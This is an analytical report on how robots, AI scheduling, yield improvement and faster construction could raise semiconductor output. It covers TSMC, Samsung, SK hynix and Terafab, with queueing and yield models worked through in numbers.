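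People in the industry expect automating maintenance to take longer than the company targets imply. The SEMI white paper reports a survey, from July and August 2025, of 79 employees of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automated maintenance to take 8.23 years, or until late 2033. About half said ten years, so the others must have averaged about six and a half, which is still beyond 2030. The survey is small and predates the recent push by the Korean companies, but the respondents work with the tools and were not defending a company announcement.

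Common standards could shorten the wait. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, November 2026) reported that the three big memory makers were developing common charging standards for the mobile robots in their fabs. A shared standard would allow one charger to serve robots from any manufacturer (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). Without it, a fab that buys robots from five companies may need five sets of chargers in a cleanroom where floor space is very expensive. Charging is a small part of the problem, though, because robots still cannot open tools designed for human hands.

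### Can robots do the rest?

Robot hands are one of the main technical obstacles. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, said at the trade show SEMICON West that the human hand can move in 23 independent ways, more than most robot hands, according to Semiconductor Engineering. He said that putting a rubber sealing ring into a tool or driving in a screw was still a significant challenge for robots. Dextro avoids the problem by fitting its arm with a purpose-built attachment for each job. This works well for a task that recurs every month on hundreds of identical chambers, but it is much less practical for repairs, where the fault may be different each time.

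Mistakes are also expensive. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so a full pod of 25 finished wafers is worth $500,000. A badly sealed chamber can damage several pods before anyone notices. If a robot looked after 100 chambers a month and got 1% of the jobs wrong, it would leave one faulty chamber every month. Technicians would leave five if Lam's upper figure of 5% applied to each of those jobs. A robot therefore only needs a lower error rate than the technicians, and it may already have one on a narrow, repetitive task.

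A robot's joints, cables and wheels can shed particles into the cleanroom, but the technician it replaces also sheds particles, even in a full-body suit. Kuka's manager sees the clearest benefit from robots where the risk of human error or contamination is high. The robot would still have to be clean enough for its job, which is easier to show if it stays outside the chamber than if it reaches inside.

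Proving that a robot does no harm takes time. A fab can check a newly serviced tool with test wafers immediately, but some defects show up only when the finished chips are tested. Because a wafer takes about three months to process, a careful trial on a single task could easily last half a year, and each new type of tool may need its own trial. Fabs could run many trials in parallel, but Samsung's plan to spend 2027 on evaluation still seems reasonable, and a fab with hundreds of different tools would need far more than one round of trials.

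Fitting robots into a running fab is another difficulty. Kuka's manager said the biggest challenge was a lack of specialists who understand both mobile robots and chipmaking. An engineer at GlobalFoundries said the hardest part was connecting the robots to the fab's other software. These problems should shrink with experience, and better AI may help write the connecting software. High upfront costs matter less while memory is sold out and every extra wafer is valuable.

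Foundry lines still seem to depend heavily on human work, though some people doubt that much is left to automate. Industry insiders put automation at 90% in wafer processing and 80% in packaging and testing, according to 钛媒体's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署*, but these percentages don't measure how much output depends on the remaining work. During a strike at Samsung in the spring of 2026, output fell by 18% on the company's memory lines and by more than half on its foundry lines, according to Clubic. These falls are only a rough measure of that dependence, because they also reflect how many people stayed away and because tools can run for a while with overdue maintenance.

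The foundry figure matters especially for AI processors, because foundries make them. It suggests that the shortage of skilled workers, which chipmakers often give as a reason for buying robots, could limit output as well as raise costs. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, has made this argument for Dextro, saying skilled workers will become scarcer as chipmaking expands into more regions. Lam sells the robot, so it has an interest in the claim, but a fab with too few technicians would leave broken tools idle for longer. In such a fab, a robot could add much more machine time than the few minutes it saves on each job.

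Robots can also work at any hour, but fabs already have technicians working day and night, so a robot would mainly help when a tool stops and nobody with the right skills is free. Dextro does not yet do this because it needs a technician to operate it. However, its remote control could let one specialist work on tools in several parts of a fab without walking between them or changing into a cleanroom suit.

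The biggest improvement would probably come from redesigning the tools. If toolmakers put parts that wear out behind standard hatches, in cartridges that a simple gripper could pull out, robots would need neither human-like hands nor a special attachment for every job. The SEMI white paper calls for a roadmap of standards covering tool design, data, communications and parts logistics. Toolmakers would have to agree on it and redesign their machines, and chipmakers would have to test the new versions. Since fabs keep their tools for many years, most of the benefit would come in fabs that chipmakers have yet to equip.

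## How AI could get more good chips from existing fabs

AI software could reduce the time tools spend waiting for wafers by sending wafers through the fab in a better order. It could also raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by finding better process settings and tracing faults sooner. Robots that maintain tools would only partly fix either problem, because a working tool can still sit idle without wafers, and a wafer that gets through every step can still carry faulty chips.

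### Why wafers wait

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the number of wafers in a fab with the time they spend there:

wafers in process = output rate × cycle time

The fab in the earlier example, with 10,000 wafer starts a month and a cycle time of three months, has 30,000 wafers in process. If better scheduling cuts the cycle time to two and a half months and wafer starts stay the same, that number falls to 25,000. The fab ships an extra 5,000 wafers once, during the change, then finishes 10,000 a month as before. To raise its output permanently, it has to start more wafers and get them through the same tools.

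Queues make this difficult, because they grow very quickly as a tool gets close to full use. Kingman's approximation, from 1961, gives the average wait at a single tool:

waiting time ≈ u ÷ (1 − u) × variability × processing time

Here u is the tool's utilisation, the share of its available time that it spends processing wafers. Variability is the average of two numbers, one for the times between arrivals and one for the processing times. Each number is the standard deviation of those times divided by their mean, then squared. If wafers arrived and finished like clockwork, variability would be zero and nobody would need a queue. For a tool that takes one hour per job, the formula gives these waits:

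| Utilisation | Average wait, variability of 1 | Average wait, variability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 85% | 5.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 92% | 11.5 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 98% | 49 hours | 24.5 hours |

If a fab halves the variability, a tool that ran at 85% utilization can run at about 92% without making wafers wait longer, which raises output by 8%. A tool that starts at 95% can reach only 97.4%, which raises output by 2.6%. While chips are scarce, chipmakers probably run their bottleneck tools closer to 95% than to 85%.

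A fab has to limit how long some wafers wait between two steps. If they wait too long, they oxidise or pick up contamination, and the fab has to rework or scrap them (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022, *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants*).

Kingman's formula also assumes a single tool in a steady state, but a fab has groups of parallel tools whose workload keeps changing. In *Simulation in Semiconductor Manufacturing Between 2000 and 2050* (Fowler, Jang and colleagues, 2025), Peter Lendermann of the simulation company D-SIMLAB says wafer fabs never reach a steady state. Adar Kalir of Intel attributes this to fluctuating demand, new products and the switch from one process to the next. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

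Repairs are one source of variability that AI could reduce. GlobalFoundries has technicians with 20 years' experience who recognise a fault at once, while new ones may take much longer over the same repair. The company has trained an AI model on five years of error logs to suggest the most likely cause and the fix, according to IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries Tames AI For Real Gains* (2026). The pilot had not yet begun, but the company expects the system to add at least two percentage points of productive time once it is fully in use, which would take a couple of years. If it works, tools would be available for more hours and wafers would flow more steadily through the fab.

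Even when output stays the same, shorter cycle times speed up learning. If half of a three-month cycle time is waiting, halving the wait shortens the cycle to two and a quarter months, so engineers who test one change after another could complete more than five rounds a year instead of four. Scheduling software can also move experimental wafers to the front of the queue. In a test on nine historical datasets from measuring tools at the hard drive maker Seagate, better schedules cut the cycle time of high-priority wafers by more than 43%, compared with about 9% for all wafers (Kopanos, Xenos and colleagues, 2020, *Advanced Production Scheduling in a Seagate Technology Wafer Fab*).

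### What scheduling trials have found

A large fab has more than 1,000 tools, and even if software could calculate the best schedule for all of them in a few hours, machine failures and late wafers would already have made it out of date. Many chipmakers therefore use hand-written rules to choose which wafer to process next, according to *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025). How much AI could improve scheduling depends a great deal on how good those rules already are.

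The largest gain in a live fab comes from Seagate's plant in Northern Ireland, which makes recording heads for hard drives. Every five minutes, a scheduler from the British company Flexciton decides which wafers and which masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) go to which lithography tool. *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography* (Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell, 2022) reports that one group of tools processed 9.4% more after the scheduler was introduced, and queue times fell by 4.3%. The paper compares several months of production before and after the change, without a control group, so a different mix of products could explain part of the gain. Two of its three authors worked for Flexciton. The whole fab's output would rise as much only if these tools were its bottleneck.

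Flexciton then tried scheduling across most of the same fab. Its software plans several steps ahead. In one case, a wafer was due to run in the evening, but the tool for its next step was down for maintenance until the following day. The software held the wafer back for four hours, with almost no overall delay to it, and ran others first. Konstantelos and colleagues calculated the effect from snapshots of the fab over 14 days. Average cycle time, weighted by wafer priority, was 9.8% shorter than if the fab had always processed the oldest wafer in the queue first, but only 1.15% shorter than with a set of well-tuned rules.

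Part of the 9.8% came from changing which wafers wait. The highest-priority wafers finished 21% faster and the lowest-priority ones 18% slower. But each calculation covered only 12 hours, so it left out any benefit that builds up as the fab stays less congested. A comparison over months would capture this, but is hard to do in a working fab because nobody knows what would have happened under the old rules.

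Other gains over good rules are similarly small. GlobalFoundries tried software from the American company minds.ai on 100 tools in New York State and gained 1.5% in productivity. The software predicts when a tool will finish, so the next wafers can arrive in time. This helps most with short jobs. If a tool stands empty for five minutes between jobs, it loses 14% of its time when each job takes 30 minutes, but less than 1% when each takes 12 hours.

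Micron's fabs matter more for AI because the company makes HBM. Its trial, also with minds.ai, used reinforcement learning to train software by trial and error on simulations and past data. The software adjusted how heavily each tool's dispatching rule weighs different factors. At first it only suggested changes, which engineers accepted or rejected each shift, and later it ran on its own. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reports that bottleneck tools processed more wafers, but it shows this only in a chart of individual shifts and gives no average. Micron seems satisfied with the method, since its agents now tune scheduling settings autonomously, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Micron's AI Transformation Journey*.

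Simulations make it easier to separate the effect of AI from that of replacing a bad rule. At the German chipmaker Infineon, Stöckermann and colleagues tested learned dispatching on a model of a real fab, where experts had tuned the rules for each group of tools. Throughput rose by at most 1%, and lateness fell by up to 4%. The same methods did considerably better on simpler public test models.

Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, report a much larger figure, with throughput 18% higher than under first-in-first-out. They trained their scheduling software on 21 scenarios from real industrial data and tested it on ten others. But a simple rule that always picks the shortest job already raised throughput by 14%, so the software was less than 4% better than that rule, a difference well within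 the margin of error. Favouring short jobs may also inflate the results for a while, since the fab still has to process the long ones.

Flexciton (2025) advertises 6 to 8% more throughput for a full fab, but doesn't say what it compared its scheduler with. A gain of 1 to 3% seems more likely for a leading-edge fab with experienced engineers, especially since TSMC already uses AI in dispatching. A 1.5% gain would equal about six weeks of growth in leading-edge capacity at the 14% annual rate that SEMI forecast.

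### Why yield matters more for large chips

Yield offers more room for improvement, at least on new processes and large chips. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. A chip with area A then has A × D defects on average, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, gives the share of chips that have no defects at all:

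Y = exp(−A × D)

AI processors are close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, and the model shows why this makes them sensitive to defects:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 82% |

Cutting the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 2.2 times as many defect-free large chips from the same wafers, but only 10% more small ones. Each further halving helps less. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any, so the formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips.

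Chip designers also reduce the effect of defects by including spare parts. An AI processor contains many copies of the same processing block, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one. Nvidia's H100 measures about 8 cm² and has 144 such blocks, of which the main version uses 132. Suppose an 8 cm² chip can be sold with up to two defects, and every defect lands in a block the chip can do without. At 0.2 defects per cm², 78% of chips are then sellable, though only 20% are perfect. Halving the defect density raises the sellable share to 95%, which gives the fab 22% more chips to sell. The simple formula, which counts only perfect chips, gives a gain of 120%. Some defects hit parts that have no spare, so the true gain is probably between these two figures.

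Yield also matters for HBM, where one bad joint between chips can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks work. Raising the success rate per layer to 99.5% increases that to 94%.

### Adjusting processes and tracing faults

The most direct way to prevent defects is to correct a process before it drifts too far. Suppose a deposition tool should lay down 50 nanometres of film at one nanometre per second, but the last wafer received 51. Software could shorten the next run by one second, but because the measurement contains some error, it might shorten it by only 0.3 seconds and correct further if the next film is also too thick. Chipmakers have long used this kind of control. Machine learning helps when many settings affect the result and changing one alters the effects of the others.

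The software can only correct what the fab measures, and measuring every wafer after every step would take far too many tools. One solution is to train a model to estimate the thickness of the film on unmeasured wafers from the temperature, pressure and gas flow inside the tool that processed them. The fab can then save its measuring tools for wafers whose estimates are uncertain or look wrong.

SK hynix uses AI in a similar way in research and development, to decide which measurements it can skip. This raised the number of measurements it can handle 30-fold and improved yield, according to Dong-A Ilbo, though the company gave no figure for the yield. The 30-fold gain applies only to measuring. A model trained on past faults may also skip a measurement that would have caught a new kind of fault.

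When a defect gets through, engineers have to find its source. Software can compare the histories of good and bad wafers and look for a tool that the bad ones have in common, but some of these links are coincidences. If the software tests 3,000 steps separately at the usual 5% significance level, about 150 will seem connected to the fault by chance. Narrowing these down requires other evidence, such as the defect's shape or its position on the wafer, and engineers may still have to run test wafers to confirm the cause.

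GlobalFoundries has an AI system in Singapore that checks wafer scans for recurring faults. It was trained on millions of old scans. People used to ignore any scan with five defects or fewer, because the wafer had passed inspection. The AI examines every scan with at least one defect, so it can catch a recurring fault before it becomes serious. IndustryWeek reports that the system cut scrap by 20%. The effect on output depends on how much the fab was scrapping before, which the company has not published. If it was scrapping 2% of its wafers, the system saved 0.4% of all wafers.

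### Finding good settings with fewer experiments

Before a fab can keep a process on target, engineers have to find settings that work. In plasma etching, for example, an electrically charged gas cuts holes into the wafer, and the result depends on the pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. Engineers call a full set of these settings a recipe. There may be trillions of possible recipes, and engineers typically test about a hundred.

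*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into a game in which engineers and algorithms used a simulator at Lam Research to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 to try, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000, to imitate the cost of real experiments. A randomly chosen recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

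The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started with no knowledge of etching and beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. The team let one failing attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

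The engineer and the best algorithm worked much better together than alone. The engineer ran the first experiments and narrowed the range of settings, and then the algorithm took over. At the best handover point, the median cost was $52,000. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little data, while handing over too late raised the cost because people were worse than the algorithm at the final fine-tuning.

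More recent systems start with some of the knowledge that those algorithms lacked. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) first train a model to imitate the etching machine. A second model works backwards from the desired result to the settings, and is tried out on the first model before it is used on the machine. It found a suitable recipe in five iterations, fewer than Bayesian optimisation or human experts needed. That count excludes the earlier experiments used to train the first model, so the method suits machines that already have plenty of data best.

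Language models can get the missing knowledge from manuals. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes recipes for optical proximity correction, which changes the shapes on a lithography mask so that the blurred image prints correctly. The agent could read process manuals, examine the parts of the layout with the largest errors and test its changes in commercial software without waiting for a wafer. On both chip layers tested, its worst error in the position of a printed edge was smaller than that of any of the seven other methods. Engineers often add special rules for difficult patterns. The agent can write new rules of this kind, while Bayesian optimisation can only use those that someone has included among its options.

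AI can sometimes predict the right settings for a physical process from only a few experiments. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, deals with coating the inside of deep, narrow holes one atomic layer at a time. In the simplest case, a model used images from as few as two experiments to predict how long the coating step must last, with an error of 5%. More complicated chemistry would probably need more data.

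### Does yield still depend on months of physical runs?

All of these results concern single steps, but the yield of a finished chip depends on thousands of steps that affect one another. There is a serious argument that AI cannot get around this. A slightly uneven film may cause a broken connection hundreds of steps later, no simulator includes all the physics, and sensors miss some causes. Engineers therefore have to send real wafers through the fab, wait about three months and look at what went wrong.

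Evidence from memory chips supports the view that chipmakers learn mainly by producing chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Each time a company's total output of a chip doubled, the cost of producing that chip fell by about 20%. Companies learned three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one a competitor made, and little of the learning carried over to the next generation of chips.

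But their data do not show how much a company could have learned from each wafer with better analysis. Suppose a process needs six rounds of improvement, each with three months in the fab and one month of analysis. That takes 24 months in total. If AI makes the analysis instant, the total falls to 18 months. If AI also doubles what the company learns from each round, three rounds are enough and the total falls to nine months, even though each round still takes three months in the fab.

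Halving the number of rounds is still an assumption. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Laura Matz, chief science and technology officer of the German materials company Merck KGaA, gives an initial estimate that algorithms can halve the number of wafers needed to optimise a material. Matz also says nobody can be sure a new material works until the fab has fully processed it. Using fewer wafers doesn't necessarily mean fewer rounds. The engineers in Kanarik and colleagues' game tested four recipes at a time on average, while the algorithms tested one. This hardly matters if each test takes a day, but with a three-month wait after each one, an algorithm that used half as many wafers could easily take longer than the engineers.

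AI would save more time by planning many experiments at once. A fab can vary the settings at several steps from wafer to wafer, and software can then work out which change had which effect. Joseph Ervin of Lam Research says simulating the full process already helps engineers work on several causes of failure together instead of one by one. Lam sells the simulation software and gives no figure for the time saved.

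Finding rare faults is harder to speed up. If a fault affects one wafer in 1,000, a test batch of 25 has only a 2.5% chance of containing it. A fab needs about 3,000 wafers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month produces that many in nine days, but a development line may take much longer. The fault has to appear before AI can recognise it, but AI can do so the first time if the fault leaves a trace in the data.

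The fab then has to approve the process change. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* says this review takes nine to 12 months, including tests on several batches of wafers, and that AI could shorten it by up to 20%, or about two months. No published trial supports the consultancy's estimate, but a modest saving is plausible because so much of the time goes into running the wafers.

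Physical runs therefore set a minimum time for each round, but the number of rounds can probably fall a lot. So far, there is good evidence of this for individual steps but little for complete chips.

### How much is left to gain

How much AI could increase a fab's output by raising utilisation and yield to 100% depends on their current levels, which leading-edge chipmakers keep secret. Suppose a fab's bottleneck tools run 92% of their available time and 80% of its chips are good enough to sell. Raising both figures to 100% would increase its output of good chips by 36%. A more realistic improvement, to 94% utilisation and 88% yield, would add 12%, equal to about 11 months of growth at 14% a year.

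Utilisation and yield both get harder to improve as they rise. Raising utilisation by the last few percentage points makes queues much longer, as the first table shows, and each halving of the defect density saves fewer chips than the one before. AI can therefore improve little in a mature process that already has high yield.

Yield falls again each time a chipmaker introduces a new process, so faster learning helps in every generation. Suppose yield on a new process normally climbs steadily from 40% to 80% over two years, and AI shortens the climb to one year. Average yield over those two years rises from 60% to 70%, giving 17% more good chips. There is no further gain until the next process arrives. If every generation gained the same 17%, output would be higher during each generation's first two years but would not grow any faster from one generation to the next.

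## How long it takes to build and start up a fab

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, and that there are no shortcuts. A company that breaks ground today would therefore reach full output in three to five years.

Whether automation could provide one depends on the critical path, the longest chain of jobs that must be done one after another. Speeding up any other job does not bring the opening forward. For example, if crews could finish wiring a cleanroom in month 18 but the transformers arrive in month 22, robots that do the wiring twice as fast would not open the fab any sooner.

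### From an empty site to full output

A company must first find a suitable site. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes and that, by some estimates, a modern fab uses 19 million litres of water a day. It adds that fabs must be well away from highways and railways because their tools are so sensitive to vibration. Local politics also matters. TSMC has told officials in Texas that a property tax cut would decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

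The chipmaker then needs permits, and how long these take depends on officials. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that found air pollution permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large US projects. Full federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average for projects of all kinds between 2010 and 2018. Congress has since exempted some fabs from these reviews. Singapore shortens the wait by preparing industrial plots with power and roads before a chipmaker asks for one.

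Building a fab takes 83,000 tons of steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs (Tom's Hardware, *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*). How fast the structure goes up depends mainly on how many crews and cranes can work at once. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, but crews can usually start building on it sooner.

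The cleanroom and its utilities are harder to build. Crews have to install air filters, cooling, power, exhaust systems and pipes for very pure water and gases. At one fab in eastern Germany, a 22,000-square-metre cleanroom needs a 40,000-square-metre utilities building, according to Exyte's *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision*. This stage depends on skilled electricians and pipefitters, and on equipment that often arrives late. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, late electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems have delayed too many recent projects, even when the builder ordered well in advance.

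Workers then move in the tools. A typical large fab has about 2,000 of them, each with around 50 connections to power, gases, water and other services, so workers make about 100,000 connections in total. A single EUV machine fills 40 freight containers. At first, delivery dates limit how fast the tools can be installed. Later, the limit is the number of specialists who can install them.

During qualification, engineers first test each tool separately and then run wafers through the whole process. Each round of test wafers takes a full cycle time, so the number of rounds determines how long qualification takes. A fab that copies a process from another fab needs fewer rounds, because engineers have already solved most of the problems. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC's first Arizona fab had almost the same defect density as its fabs in Taiwan (TSMC (2026)).

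The ramp takes long because the company adds tools in batches while engineers improve the yield. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC ramps its newest process in Taiwan, where the fabs can work closely with its researchers, so a spare building elsewhere would not necessarily speed up the ramp.

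Much of the schedule for TSMC's second Arizona fab comes after the building work. TSMC had completed construction by January 2026. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) gave October as the planned start of tool installation. In mid-October Wei confirmed that tools were moving in and said volume production was expected in the third quarter of 2027 (聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). That leaves at least 18 months between the end of construction and volume production, which faster construction would not have shortened. TSMC probably spent much of the time before October on the cleanroom and utilities, since Hartware reports that TSMC was hiring specialists in those systems.

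### Why published building times differ

VerWey used industry data on about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest, at 584 days. Taiwan averaged 654 days, and the Americas, where most of the fabs were in the United States, averaged 736.

Exyte's figures show a much wider gap, with 38 months for a fab in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. The two sets of figures measure different things:

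| Region | Months before construction starts (Exyte) | Months of construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) | Construction start to production (VerWey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 (Americas) |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 (with Middle East) |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 (Southeast Asia) |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

Exyte counts from the start of design and permit work, while VerWey counts from the start of construction. Design and permit work accounts for eight months of Exyte's 19-month gap between the two countries, and construction accounts for the other 11.

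The end points probably differ too. Exyte constructs buildings and their utilities, so its construction times most likely end when the tools can be moved in, while VerWey's times run until production begins. VerWey's averages for the 2010s, which are closer in time to Exyte's figures, are 30 months for the United States and 21 for Taiwan. They exceed Exyte's construction times by six and eight months, which is about how long installing and qualifying the first tools might take.

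Exyte's evidence for Taiwan is also thin. The 19 months come from a single large fab that Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz declined to name, according to TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025). TechSpot adds that an American company owned the fab, which suggests that location matters more than the owner's nationality.

The average time to build and start up a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Permits explain less of this increase than the title of VerWey's study implies, because most permit work happens before his count of days begins. Lost experience is a more likely cause, since the number of new US fabs fell from 55 to 22 over the same period. There is little evidence that larger fabs take longer, perhaps because a bigger site has room for more crews. Fabs designed for at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655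 and 731 days on average, depending on the region, which is close to the average for all fabs.

Wei's range of two to three years fits both sets of figures reasonably well, though neither set includes the ramp. Adding one to two years for the ramp to VerWey's 22-month average gives about three to four years from the start of construction to full output.

### Planned dates and real ones

When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It began volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

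The second Arizona fab's production date, the third quarter of 2027, is earlier than the 2028 date that TSMC had set by 2024 but later than its original target of 2026. The company does seem to be getting faster. Hartware, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, after the first Arizona building took up to three years. It attributes this to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. The third Arizona fab could contribute as early as 2028, ahead of its earlier target, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

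Intel's Ohio site was delayed much longer. Intel announced it in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025, Intel moved the start to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match demand and manage its capital responsibly. Construction robots would have done little to shorten this kind of delay.

TSMC also adjusts its schedules to demand. In July 2026, Wei said that when its additional $100 billion of Arizona fabs open would depend on the market and on customers (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Wei doubts that customers' forecasts can all come true at once, and TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. This caution is sensible because fabs take so long to build that a company has to commit the money years before it knows the demand. If fabs took one year to build, chipmakers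 could wait for better information and would probably take more risks.

New fabs will only slowly ease the memory makers' shortage of cleanroom space. SK hynix's Yongin fab is due in 2027. Micron planned in 2022 to start building in New York State in 2024, but broke ground there only in January 2026 (Rhumbix's *Weekly Construction Market Intelligence Report* (2026)). At Wei's pace of two to three years, that fab would not produce chips before 2028.

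Chipmakers could get around the problem by building cleanrooms before they need them. Exyte puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at more than $20 billion, of which the structure accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion, so a company could prepare the space early and buy the tools when demand appears. It would pay for an empty building in the meantime, but it could respond to a shortage much sooner. When an analyst suggested this in April, Wei replied only that TSMC was speeding up both its cleanroom construction and its tool purchases.

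TSMC has responded mainly by trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at the same time, compared with the usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Some of these are packaging plants. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts 13 of the roughly 20 in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

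Little's law applies to fabs under construction just as it does to wafers in a fab:

fabs finished per year = fabs under construction ÷ years to build each one

If each fab takes two and a half years to build, having 20 under construction means finishing eight a year, compared with about two before. TSMC can therefore add capacity much faster without building any single fab faster, as long as it can find enough workers, tools and money.

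### Terafab as a test

The most ambitious attempt to build faster is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building in Grimes County, Texas. They plan more than 100 million square feet (9.3 million square metres) of manufacturing space, and the first phase will cost $16.8 billion (Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026)). The largest building in the world today has about 18 million square feet. By Exyte's figures, $16.8 billion is slightly less than the cost of one leading-edge fab, so the first phase is probably a small part of the whole.

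The early stages have gone quickly. Musk announced the project in March 2026, and his team was asking toolmakers for quotes by about April. *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (2026) reports visible site work by mid-August, and Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) reports the first concrete foundations by late September. Dodge Construction Network, which tracks US building projects, dates the start of the first phase to October. Even by that later date, construction started seven months after the announcement, half the 14 months Exyte gives for the United States, although some planning must have happened before March. Local and state governments helped with tax breaks. The site will also have its own gas generators and take water from a nearby reservoir, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

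Musk is aiming for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but he admits that the schedule is very uncertain. The test chip is due only seven or eight months after construction started in Grimes County, so it will probably come from the smaller research fab that Tesla began building near Austin in April 2026.

Volume production in the second half of 2028 would come 21 to 26 months after the October start, while the average US fab of the 2010s took 30 months to begin any production. If installing and qualifying Terafab's tools takes nine to 11 months, as at TSMC's second Arizona fab, the cleanroom has to be ready by March 2028 at the latest. That would be 17 months after construction started, compared with Exyte's figures of 24 months for the United States and 13 for Taiwan. Finishing the building in that time looks difficult but possible.

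Production is the less believable part, because neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run a leading-edge fab. They plan to use a process from Intel, which would save them years of development, but they would still have to reach a good yield. An experienced operator would help. TSMC has discussed using part of Terafab, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it uses there. Musk says his own companies will build and run the factory, though TSMC could rent part of it (Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026)).

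### Which delays automation could cut

Automation only shortens the months in which the amount of available labour sets the pace:

new total = months paced by other things + months paced by labour ÷ speed-up

Suppose a fab takes 40 months from the first permit application to volume production. Labour limits the pace for 24 of those months, and permits, late equipment and test wafers take up the other 16.

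| Speed-up of the labour | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 40 months |
| 2 times | 28 months |
| 3 times | 24 months |
| 10 times | 18 months |
| Unlimited | 16 months |

Tripling the speed of the work saves 16 months, and making it infinitely fast saves only eight more. The real split between months that faster work can shorten and months that it can't is uncertain and surely varies between sites. Faster work would also turn some jobs that now have time to spare into bottlenecks.

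Builders in Taiwan already get much of this speed-up without robots. Exyte's construction time there is 13 months, a little over half the American figure. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference partly to round-the-clock work and experienced crews, who need fewer detailed drawings. Builders in America could also work at night, but they would need many more workers. If a fab takes 35 million hours of work and each worker does 170 hours a month, finishing in 24 months requires about 8,600 workers on average, and finishing in 13 months requires about 15,800. The White House estimates that TSMC's whole Arizona expansion supports about 12,000 construction jobs (IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026)).

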